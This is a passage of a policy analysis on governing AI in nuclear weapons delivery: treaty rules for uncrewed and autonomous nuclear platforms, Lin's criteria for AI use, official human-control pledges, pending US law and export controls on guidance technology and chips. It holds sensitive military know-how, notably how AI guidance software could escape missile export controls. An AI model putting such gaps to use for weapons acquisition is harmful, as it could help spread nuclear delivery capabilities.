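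The effect of the software rule depends almost entirely on which software it covers. This version covers only machine learning, so it would allow the older weapons and restrict newer ones whose software outsiders can only guess at. If the summary of SIPRI's survey is right that China has put AI into the DF-26 and its glide vehicles, China might have to remove software from weapons it already fields. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian source who suggests that Poseidon might use AI to evade submarine hunters, and a naval analyst, H. I. Sutton, who expects it to take a simple, direct and reliable route.

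The rule also fits the accident argument poorly. It would ban a trained network that helps a missile dodge an interceptor minutes before impact, although a human has already ordered that attack. It would allow an uncrewed bomber to circle for a week with a live bomb if engineers had written its autopilot by hand. The best general argument for the rule is Nelson's finding, in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (2025), that new military technologies are more likely to strengthen defence when arms control covers the qualities of weapons rather than their quantities. Critics reply that AI changes too fast for a treaty to keep up. Perry World House thinks this objection is overstated, because armed forces absorb new software slowly and an agreement would govern capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months.

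### One-way weapons and the platform rule

Poseidon shows why the platform rule needs a further test. A treaty could exempt ordinary missiles by banning only craft that normally return, which is the line Horowitz and colleagues draw. That would also exempt Poseidon, although it travels alone for longer than any bomber mission and shares most of the dangers of a patrol. At 70 knots it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. If Moscow and Washington agreed to stop fighting during the second day, the torpedo would keep going unless Russia had built it to receive a recall order and the order got through.

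The line between one-way and returning craft is also blurring because some one-way weapons can now return. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. CNAS includes these weapons in its rules because the difference between some of them and other uncrewed platforms is shrinking, citing Israel's Rotem, which can fly home if its operator does not use it. A nuclear weapon built this way would be a missile or a platform depending on whether it attacked.

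A treaty could instead forbid any nuclear weapon to leave its last human crew before someone has made the final decision to use it. This rule fits the accident argument better than a test of whether the craft returns. It would allow a cruise missile, and a Poseidon torpedo fired at New York after an order to destroy the city. It would ban an uncrewed bomber on patrol and a Poseidon that waits on the seabed for a signal, as one Russian expert claims it can. The rule's weakness is that a Poseidon's legality would depend on its orders, which nobody outside the Russian navy could see.

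A limit on endurance would depend on the hardware alone. Suppose that a treaty banned any uncrewed nuclear weapon that could travel for more than twelve hours. It would allow ballistic missiles, which arrive within about half an hour, and the American AGM-86B cruise missile, which flies for less than three hours. It would ban Burevestnik, which has reportedly flown for about fifteen hours, Poseidon, which could travel for more than seventy at full speed, and North Korea's Haeil drone, which North Korea says has travelled for 71. The twelve-hour threshold is arbitrary, and the treaty would ban a long-endurance weapon even if it were released close to its target and its trip might take only an hour. But the limit would remove the weapons that spend days beyond human control and, apart from uncrewed bombers, leave the rest in place. Among the one-way weapons already tested, those it would ban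 belong to Russia and North Korea, so the other nuclear-armed states would give up much less.

### Drones near submarines and command networks

Four of the five rules do not cover a conventional drone that follows a missile submarine, because it carries no nuclear weapon. The drone can still endanger a state's second-strike capability, and Kimball worries that autonomous weapons loitering near nuclear forces could do the same. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also treats AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk, separate from risks in NC3.

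Horowitz and colleagues think that claims of a "transparent ocean" exaggerate the threat to submarines. Cheap underwater drones have small sensors that detect a submarine only at short range, and their batteries run down. They must pass on what they find through water, which carries little data and not very far. A fleet hunting a submarine has to detect it, identify it, fix its position and keep contact until a weapon arrives. If each of these four steps succeeds with probability *a*, the chance of destroying one submarine is *a*⁴, and the chance of destroying all *n* submarines at sea is

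*P* = *a*⁴ⁿ.

With four submarines and *a* at 80 per cent, *P* is about 3 per cent. If better drones raise *a* to 95 per cent, *P* rises to 44 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that every step is independent, but they show how moderate gains at each step can sharply increase the threat to a whole fleet. Real hunters would do worse if the submarines' defenders jammed or destroyed the drones, and better if one new sensor worked against every boat at once.

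The judgement dates from 2019, and part of it has weakened. Horowitz and colleagues relied on the time an armed ship or aircraft needs to reach the submarine, and noted that armed uncrewed vehicles could shorten it. The *Excalibur* has since fired a torpedo, which removed a practical obstacle, but the harder problems of finding the submarine and communicating under water remain. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may also raise its alert level or give local commanders authority to launch.

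A stand-off rule addresses this fear. CNAS suggests that states consider zones that exclude armed uncrewed systems. A navy would have to reveal roughly where its submarines patrol to draw such zones around them. It could instead declare very large zones, or protect only the waters outside its bases and well-known chokepoints. Horowitz and colleagues find that only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through chokepoints to threaten their main targets, so a rule limited to such waters would help those two states most. It would also let crewed attack submarines do the same trailing, as they have for decades. The case for singling out drones is that a navy could send many more of them, and that even an unarmed one may be able to expose a submarine to others with only its sonar, which a zone that excludes only armed drones would not prevent.

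In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University make parallel proposals for protecting nuclear command networks. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and Jiang wants a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson worries that the victim of such an attack could not tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Her rule would still allow a human to order the attack, which might frighten the victim just as much. A stricter rule would ban all cyberattacks on NC3, whether a human or an AI started them.

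Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke a nuclear reply. In his one recent example, he writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he does not identify the weapon or the site. The example is ambiguous because Pakistan did not reply with nuclear weapons. If the attack happened as he describes it, it shows that a state may take this risk and that the other side may hold back. Jiang also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since they could otherwise sign the same text and allow their machines different degrees of autonomy.

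## The case for self-restraint by each nuclear-armed state

A nuclear-armed state can keep risky software out of its own missiles without any other state's agreement. It buys the software and trains the crews, and it is often the first to suffer when one of its weapons crashes. Supporters of self-restraint conclude that each state should decide what AI may do in each function of its nuclear forces, whether or not a treaty follows.

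Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a state can deal alone with the danger of misusing AI in its own nuclear forces. Preventing an adversary's AI from finding and destroying those forces would require an agreement, which Lin doubts states will reach because he thinks nobody could verify it.

Lin's example from early warning is a false alarm in November 1979, set off when a training tape somehow got into an American computer in use for nuclear command. Lin argues that an AI built to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the data to see the mistake. The United States could leave such an AI out of its warning system whatever Russia did with its own, and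 would be safer for it.

States have limited their nuclear forces without a treaty before. The United States ended its armed bomber patrols after the Thule crash, and in 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons through parallel pledges.

A state acting alone also avoids some of the problems of drafting a treaty, such as having to define "AI" in words a rival will accept. It can write a rule for one component and tighten the rule after a failed test. It can also adopt AI where doing so adds to human control. The Pentagon continuously checks the conduct, health and finances of people who handle nuclear weapons. Lin suggests that AI could pick out items in those records for a human to review, and that a program could recognise an authorised person by their walk before a door opens.

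### Lin's six criteria

Lin lists six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky:

- The stakes are low, and a mistake does little harm.
- Companies are developing the same application or something similar.
- People have time to review the output before anyone acts on it.
- Engineers can check the output against a clear ground truth.
- The rest of the system still works without the AI.
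- Some mechanism independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

He offers no common scale for weighing the conditions and thinks none exists. A policymaker should count how many conditions a proposed use meets, and the more it meets, the better the case for it. The table applies the conditions to two programs, one that predicts when a missile's parts will fail and one aboard a nuclear cruise missile that recognises targets.

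| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Target recognition in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly. An error usually costs a spare part or some labour | No. An error could put a nuclear warhead on the wrong place |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes. Airlines predict failures in aircraft | Partly. Cars recognise objects, but rarely meet decoys |
| Time for review | Yes. Days or weeks | No. Nobody can see the output |
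| Ground truth | Yes. Technicians can test the part | Partly. On a test range, but not in war |
| Works without the AI | Yes. Crews replace parts on a fixed schedule | Only if the target is fixed |
| Independent safeguard | Yes. Ordinary inspections | Partly. A limit on where the warhead can arm |

A maintenance program compares readings from a missile's batteries, valves and gyroscopes with the records of parts that later failed, to identify which parts technicians should replace. Lin treats this as a model of low-stakes use. The stakes are low for a single missile, but the same program would examine every missile in the force. If it missed a defect in a whole batch of gyroscopes, the president would have fewer working weapons than he believed. The comparison with commercial maintenance also has limits, because an airliner's engine runs every day and produces a lot of data, whereas a missile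 sits in its silo for years and the air force fires only a few in tests. Letting the program add replacements to the schedule but never cancel them would remove most of the risk, because its mistakes would then waste only parts and labour.

Target recognition fares much worse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a missile searches an area containing one mobile launcher and 99 other trucks, and that its software classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. On average it would flag about one launcher and one other truck. If the missile attacked the first vehicle it flagged, it would hit the wrong one more than a third of the time. Decoys would make the result worse.

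Because nobody would review the choice of target, a safeguard would have to be inside the weapon. Engineers could have a separate navigation unit let the warhead arm only within a box of coordinates that planners set before launch. That would meet Lin's demand for a fix that does not depend on the AI, and it would stop the missile from destroying a city in the wrong country, but the missile could still attack the wrong truck inside the box. Removing the recognition software works only for a fixed target, which hardly requires it.

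Recognition of a moving target therefore meets none of the six conditions in full. Lin's method gives a clear answer here because the two cases are so different, but counting conditions is a weak test when cases are closer. Target-recognition software with a good commercial counterpart, thorough testing and an off switch would meet three of the six conditions, yet one error could still kill a hundred thousand people. A state could instead require low stakes, time for review or an independent safeguard before counting the other conditions, since these limit the harm when the software is wrong.

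The list also covers software, mainly machine learning, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to put crews on its bombers. A government could apply the list to an uncrewed bomber with a conventional autopilot and find no problem.

### What governments have promised

Lin and Saalman quote the main human-control pledges. The table gives their key words, along with those of two American rules.

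| Text | Key words | Form and standing |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" at every step that is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy document, not explicitly overturned |
| British Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence ministry policy |
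| French, British and US working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by two leaders, one of whom has left office |
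| US defence authorization act for 2025, Section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Enacted, but as a statement of policy |
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Pentagon rule, which the president has ordered it to update |

None of the four pledges requires anyone to be aboard the weapon or to steer it. If Russia adopted the American sentence word for word, it could still launch a Poseidon torpedo that crosses an ocean by itself. The president would order the attack, officers would check the order and pass it on, and the crew of the *Khabarovsk* would launch the torpedo. Humans would have made the decision and carried it out, so Russia would have kept its promise. The British text even allows AI in the country's "strategic systems", provided politicians keep control of the weapons.

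Only the word "executing" might extend the American text further. If it covered everything up to the detonation, every ballistic missile would break the pledge, because no human is in the loop after launch. The pledge must therefore stop earlier, presumably at the launch. An American president who wanted to use an uncrewed bomber could count its take-off as the launch and claim to have kept the pledge.

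The pledges also leave room for AI before the decision. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from the satellites to a confident recommendation to the president. In his view, this would technically satisfy a promise of human control, although all the president's information would come from the machine. The objection applies to the British text and the Biden-Xi statement. It applies less to the American text, which also covers actions critical to "informing" the president, though Lin finds it unclear whether this includes the assessment of early warning. Su and colleagues find the same gap among states more generally, which agree that humans should stay in control but have not defined which actions this covers.

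That leaves the armed forces to decide whether to keep crews. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. His remark addresses uncrewed delivery more directly than any of the pledges in the table, but it was one commander's preference and is ten years old.

### American law and the Pentagon's directive

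Congress has addressed delivery systems more directly than the presidents have. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 lists several ways AI might weaken nuclear safeguards, including through "the functionality of weapons systems", according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. A guidance program that made a missile unreliable would go against that policy. The section also affirms the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires "positive human actions". But its title is "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Such provisions state Congress's opinion and usually create no duty that a court could enforce. The text says what AI "should not" do but doesn't forbid any particular use.

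The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the act's separate subtitle on AI. The Institute for Law & AI counts a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions.

Congress is now considering a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The bill would make the launch-order rule American law, but it would still permit an uncrewed bomber that took off and released its weapon on human orders. The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had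 proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier.

Another part of the committee's text would require autonomous weapons to include a way to intervene or terminate. If that applied to a nuclear cruise missile that recognised its own targets, the missile would need a recall or self-destruct link, which the United States has deliberately left out of its operational nuclear missiles. An enemy could use such a link to disable the missile, so the Pentagon would probably give up target recognition instead. A general rule on autonomous weapons might therefore limit AI in nuclear delivery more than the ban written for nuclear weapons.

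None of this was law by the middle of October 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the House text has a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, but Liang finds it less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. The two chambers could therefore drop the nuclear ban when they negotiate.

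The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026 and the U.S. Senate referred to a committee, would regulate what happens after launch. If an uncrewed platform lost its radio link, its software could not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The clause makes no exception for nuclear weapons, so it would seem to cover an uncrewed B-21 on a nuclear mission. It comes close to a targeting rule in national law, but it lets the operator's earlier choice be either a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, or a general class of targets. If the operator had chosen a class of ship before the link failed, the software could still pick among ships of that class.

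Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general rule on autonomy in weapons, already applies. It requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Michael Horowitz, who helped to draft the 2023 version, says it leaves out the word "loop" on purpose. In his view, the word suggests that someone watches a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible.

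Saalman points out that the United States therefore uses the term "human control" for nuclear decisions and "human judgement" for conventional force, which may cause confusion over dual-capable platforms. A B-21 could carry conventional bombs one day and nuclear bombs the next. If the Pentagon approved software for the conventional mission under the looser standard of human judgement, the same software would still be in the aircraft for the nuclear mission.

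### How long the promises last

President Donald Trump's administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so the 2022 review has no successor, but the United States has continued to repeat its pledge. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, repeated the pledge's central sentence to the Senate and added that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference also included the pledge.

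Other executive rules changed quickly. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, replacing one Biden had issued less than twenty months earlier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. The phrase about human judgement may therefore be changed or removed.

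Observers disagree about the direction of the change. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds the administration more careful than it was in 2025. The memorandum gives some support to both readings, because it calls for faster adoption and also for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) puts it. For a nuclear rival, the direction of the change matters less than how easily one president could reverse another's directive by signing a new one.

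In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they sell to the Pentagon. Liang reports that the department then took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that would not drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. If the department may use these models for anything lawful, the limits have to be in the law. Of the nuclear provisions quoted above, Congress has enacted only Section 1638, which is mild.

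China has changed its wording twice. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, and that humans should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024 Xi joined Biden in naming nuclear weapons. Saalman found that, a year later, China returned to the older wording in its white paper on arms control, asking that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" without mentioning nuclear weapons in that passage.

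Saalman reads the return to broader wording as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and may change. That is reasonable, but broader wording is not always weaker, and China has not withdrawn the 2024 statement. A promise about weapon systems could cover a missile or an underwater drone, which a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons does not. If "relevant" systems included ballistic missiles, the 2021 text would even require a way to stop them in flight. But only Beijing decides which systems are relevant, so no one can ever show that it has broken its promise.

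India has given no comparable pledge on AI, and its diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. However, its published 2003 doctrine allows only a council under the prime minister to authorise nuclear use. This in effect requires people to order any launch, though the doctrine does not mention machines. In May 2025 India told a United Nations group on autonomous weapons that human judgement was essential, but asked for any framework to exclude uncrewed vehicles. India seems willing to promise that a human will decide on nuclear use, but not to accept limits on delivery vehicles.

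### When restraint holds: an illustration

A small model shows when a state would restrain itself without a treaty. Suppose that an uncrewed nuclear system would bring its owner a deterrent value of *v* and an expected accident cost of *a*. If a rival deploys a similar system, the value to the owner rises by *d*, perhaps because its older forces have become easier to destroy. Compared with abstaining, a state that deploys the system gains

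*v* − *a* if the rival abstains, and *v* + *d* − *a* if the rival deploys.

Let *v* be 4 and *d* be 3. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

| Accident cost *a* | Gain if the rival abstains | Gain if the rival deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4 | −1 | The state abstains whatever the rival does |
| 5 | −1 | +2 | The state abstains only while the rival does |
| 3 | +1 | +4 | The state deploys whatever the rival does |

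When the accident cost *a* is 8, a state would abstain even without a pledge, so a pledge adds little. The end of the armed B-52 patrols fits this case fairly well. Two crashes in two years had raised *a*, and missiles in silos and submarines had reduced the value of keeping bombers in the air.

With a cost of 5, each state's choice depends on what it believes about the other. If it thinks the rival will deploy with probability *q*, it expects to gain *v* + *qd* − *a*, so it deploys when

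*q* > (*a* − *v*) / *d*.

Here that threshold is one third, so two governments that would both prefer to abstain may still build the system if each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other is building one. A credible pledge can help by lowering *q*, but vague wording such as "relevant weapon systems" does little to reassure anyone.

With a cost of 3, a state deploys even if its rival has given up the weapon. Russia's Poseidon torpedo may fit this case. Russia presents it as a way past American missile defences, so its value to Moscow depends on those defences and hardly at all on whether the United States builds a nuclear torpedo too. If so, American restraint over uncrewed bombers would not persuade Russia to give it up. An uncrewed B-21 on nuclear patrol is probably closer to the opposite case, because the United States already has missile submarines and crewed bombers, and losing an aircraft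 would cost it a great deal.

These positions can change as the technology improves. Better software should make crashes and lost links rarer, and so reduce *a*. A state that rejected a system as too dangerous when *a* was 8 might consider it at 5 and deploy it at 3, even if its rival's behaviour had not changed. Self-restraint that rests on the risk of accidents may therefore weaken as AI becomes more reliable. A government that wants it to last would have to find another reason for it or write it into law while the danger is still obvious.

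The model also leaves out any harm to others, such as when the bombs at Palomares fell on Spanish farmland. Suppose that each side's system does 5 units of harm to the other side, through accidents and the fear of attack, and that *a* is 3. If both deploy, each gains 4 and loses 5, for a result of −1. If both abstain, each gets 0. Both would be better off without the weapons, but a state that gives up its system alone falls from −1 to −5, so neither will do it without a binding promise from the other.

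## The case for controlling exports of the technology

North Korea is unlikely to sign a treaty on its underwater drones or give them up voluntarily, but it still needs parts that other governments can refuse to sell. If a state can't make every component of an autonomous nuclear weapon, the states that supply the rest can slow it down without its consent and without inspectors on its territory. Each government only has to police its own companies and trust the other suppliers to do the same.

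Governments wrote most of the missile controls before machine learning was of much use in guidance. The rules fit machine learning better than their age suggests, because they mostly describe what a component does and how accurately, regardless of the technique it uses.

### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement that the United States and six other governments set up in 1987. It now has 35 partners, including five of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines without joining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Israel follows them too. The regime has no inspectors or court. Each partner applies the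 guidelines through its own law and decides alone whether to grant an export licence.

The MTCR's main test is whether a rocket or uncrewed aircraft can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Those that can belong to Category I, along with their main subsystems. The founders chose 500 kg because they expected a new nuclear state's first warheads to weigh about that much. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, partners apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and do not sell factories for making Category I goods. Category II covers less sensitive goods, many with civilian uses, which partners judge case by case.

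A buyer can increase a missile's range by reducing its payload. In the 1980s Iraqi engineers roughly halved the weight of the Soviet Scud missile's warhead and enlarged its fuel tanks, which extended its range from 300 km to more than 600. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore requires officials to consider what a missile could do after such a change. They also measure an uncrewed aircraft's range one way, on full tanks, and ignore any limit set by its radio link. A drone that loses contact with its operators at 200 km still counts as long-range if it has enough fuel to fly 300. This rule suits autonomous weapons because software can take control when radio contact is lost.

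The MTCR covers delivery systems "other than manned aircraft". France could therefore sell India the Rafale fighter, which Saalman lists as nuclear-capable, without the sale falling under Category I, although an uncrewed aircraft with the same range and payload would have been covered. The MTCR thus already makes the distinction between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that a ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms would need. Its annex also places software that lets a large crewed aircraft fly uncrewed in Category I, so a state that wanted to buy such software to convert its bombers would face a presumption of denial.

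The regime covers underwater weapons less well. Its lists of complete systems contain only rockets and uncrewed aircraft, so they would not include Russia's Poseidon or North Korea's Haeil. Partners may also export listed navigation instruments as part of a "marine/submarine vessel". The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate group that controls conventional arms and dual-use goods, fills some of this gap by listing uncrewed submersibles that can set their own course without real-time human help.

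### Treating drones as fighters

The United States has twice loosened the rules for uncrewed aircraft without waiting for its partners. In 2020 it began treating selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, a policy the Biden administration kept. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone requests much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department wanted reliable deliveries to foreign partners and a stronger position against competitors. An official told Reuters that the alternative was "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters expected the change to allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

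The case for looser export controls has some merit. An MQ-9 drone is slow and easy to shoot down, so it is poorly suited to carrying a scarce nuclear warhead. The Congressional Research Service cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down the danger of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles, and finds it unclear whether any country is trying to do so. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and describes the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution".

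Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that weaker controls on drones could legitimise weaker controls on conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles. The 2025 policy gives his warning more weight because it relies on an analogy between drones and fighter aircraft, some of which carry nuclear bombs, instead of a measurable speed threshold like the one in the 2020 policy.

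The American change leaves in place another safeguard in the guidelines, under which a government should presume denial if it judges that a buyer means to use any missile or listed item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The State Department also says its reviews will still guard against such sales. The looser policy therefore matters most where the buyer's intentions are unclear or might change after delivery. It also makes a platform rule harder to argue for, since the United States, the regime's leading founder, no longer treats the absence of a crew as a reason for special caution.

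### Wassenaar and the catch-all rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and India but not China, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Its lists cover sensors, lasers, computers and marine equipment, including many parts that might be used in a guidance system as well as in a car or a survey ship.

All decisions need consensus, so Russia can block any of them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that Russian vetoes stopped several additions to the lists. Russia has also obstructed the admission of new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

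The lists do still change, though. At the December 2025 plenary, members updated the entries on imaging sensors, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The missile regime, which also works by consensus, is slow to change its list as well. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the March 2024 edition of the regime's annex changed only the entry for a type of steel, and that the European Union was still working from that edition in November 2025.

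Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to act without Russia's agreement. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing circuits, chip-making equipment and quantum technology to the EU's own control list after Russia blocked such items in Wassenaar, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies* describes a US licence exception for countries that adopt matching controls. American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out (WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024)).

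A Russian veto can block a common control list, but each government can still refuse to sell. Because national lists then differ slightly, a buyer refused by one country may find a seller in another. This is a moderate problem for AI guidance, because most of the states that make the best sensors and processors, with the major exception of China, now coordinate without Russia.

No list can name every useful part, so governments also have catch-all rules for unlisted items. MTCR partners must require a licence for such an item once the authorities have told the exporter that it may be for a missile or drone meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who knows of such a purpose should report it, and the authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence. Even an office computer may need a licence if the seller knows it will go into a nuclear missile. American regulations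 have their own catch-all rule for drones.

How well a catch-all control works depends on how much the government knows about the buyer. Intelligence officers have to link a purchase to a missile programme before the goods leave, which is hard when thousands of honest customers order the same parts. The missile regime's catch-all also exempts crewed aircraft.

### Controls on advanced chips

American controls on AI chips are more directly connected with autonomous weapons, at least in their stated purpose. When the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022, it argued that China used advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction and improve its autonomous military systems. The purpose of the latest rule, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and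 foreign policy interests".

The controls became both looser and tighter during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, applicants must also confirm that the chips are not for a military, nuclear or missile end use. The reliability of that confirmation depends on how much the exporter knows about what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

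Ten months later the bureau turned to remote access. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, the rule applies to the chips it already has, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also extends the licence requirement to shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American law had previously required licences for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-owned companies everywhere, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

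The bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each operation, in bits.

An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI models, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new rule applies above a total TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

The same rule removed the only American control aimed at trained AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a licence requirement for the weights (the numerical parameters) of the largest closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the requirement has been formally removed.

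### One guidance computer under the rules

Suppose a company in an MTCR country wants to sell a guidance computer to a state with a missile programme. The computer contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and a processor. Its image-recognition software finds the target in pictures from a camera in the missile's nose and corrects the course. The company could sell the whole computer or only some of its parts.

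| What crosses the border | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The complete guidance computer | Category I if usable in a large missile and accurate to 3.33 per cent of its range |
| Software written or altered to run it | Category I |
| Gyroscopes alone | Category II if usable in such missiles and they drift by less than half a degree an hour |
| An ordinary processor board | Outside the missile list, but within reach of the catch-all |
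| An ordinary camera | Outside the missile list; Wassenaar lists some cameras |
| A published image-recognition model | Exempt from the missile list |
| An engineer's help in fitting the model to the missile | Controlled as far as national law allows |
| A university course in computer vision | Outside the controls as general knowledge |

Exports of the complete box would almost certainly face a presumption of denial. The MTCR annex defines a guidance set as equipment that works out a vehicle's position and sends commands to correct its path. The accuracy threshold is 3.33 per cent of range, which means that half the missiles fired over 300 km land within 10 km of the target. Nearly any working guidance set can achieve this.

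Software written or modified for that guidance set is in the same category as the set itself, and the annex expressly includes software that improves accuracy. This applies whether engineers wrote the software's rules by hand or a training program produced them. The export rule does not need to define "AI" because it identifies the software by its function.

The annex does not cover published software, or general-purpose software that anyone can buy and install. Many good image-recognition models are free to download. If the company adapts one to recognise missile launchers and fits it to the guidance computer, it has modified software for a missile and needs a licence. But if the buyer's engineers do the same work in their own country, nobody has exported controlled software. The catch-all doesn't stop the download either, because the person who published the model knows nothing about this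 user and makes no sale that a government could block.

Macartney (2023) makes the general point in *With AI, regulations must come before benefits* that the export regimes were not designed for intangible technology that keeps changing. This is true of general-purpose models but too sweeping for know-how. The missile annex defines technology to include algorithms, training and consulting services, so a government can require a licence for an engineer's advice even if the engineer sends no goods. The guidelines call for design and production knowledge to receive as much scrutiny as equipment. Controls on advice are harder to enforce than controls on goods, however, because a conversation leaves no customs record.

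Know-how may matter more than the AI model itself. A buyer who downloads a model still has to learn how a launcher looks through a particular sensor at high speed and in bad weather, and how the missile should behave when the software's output is uncertain. Data from real flight tests would help a great deal. States that want to slow the spread of AI guidance would therefore do better to require export licences for test data, specialised training and engineering services than to try to control general-purpose software.

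### How much computing a missile needs

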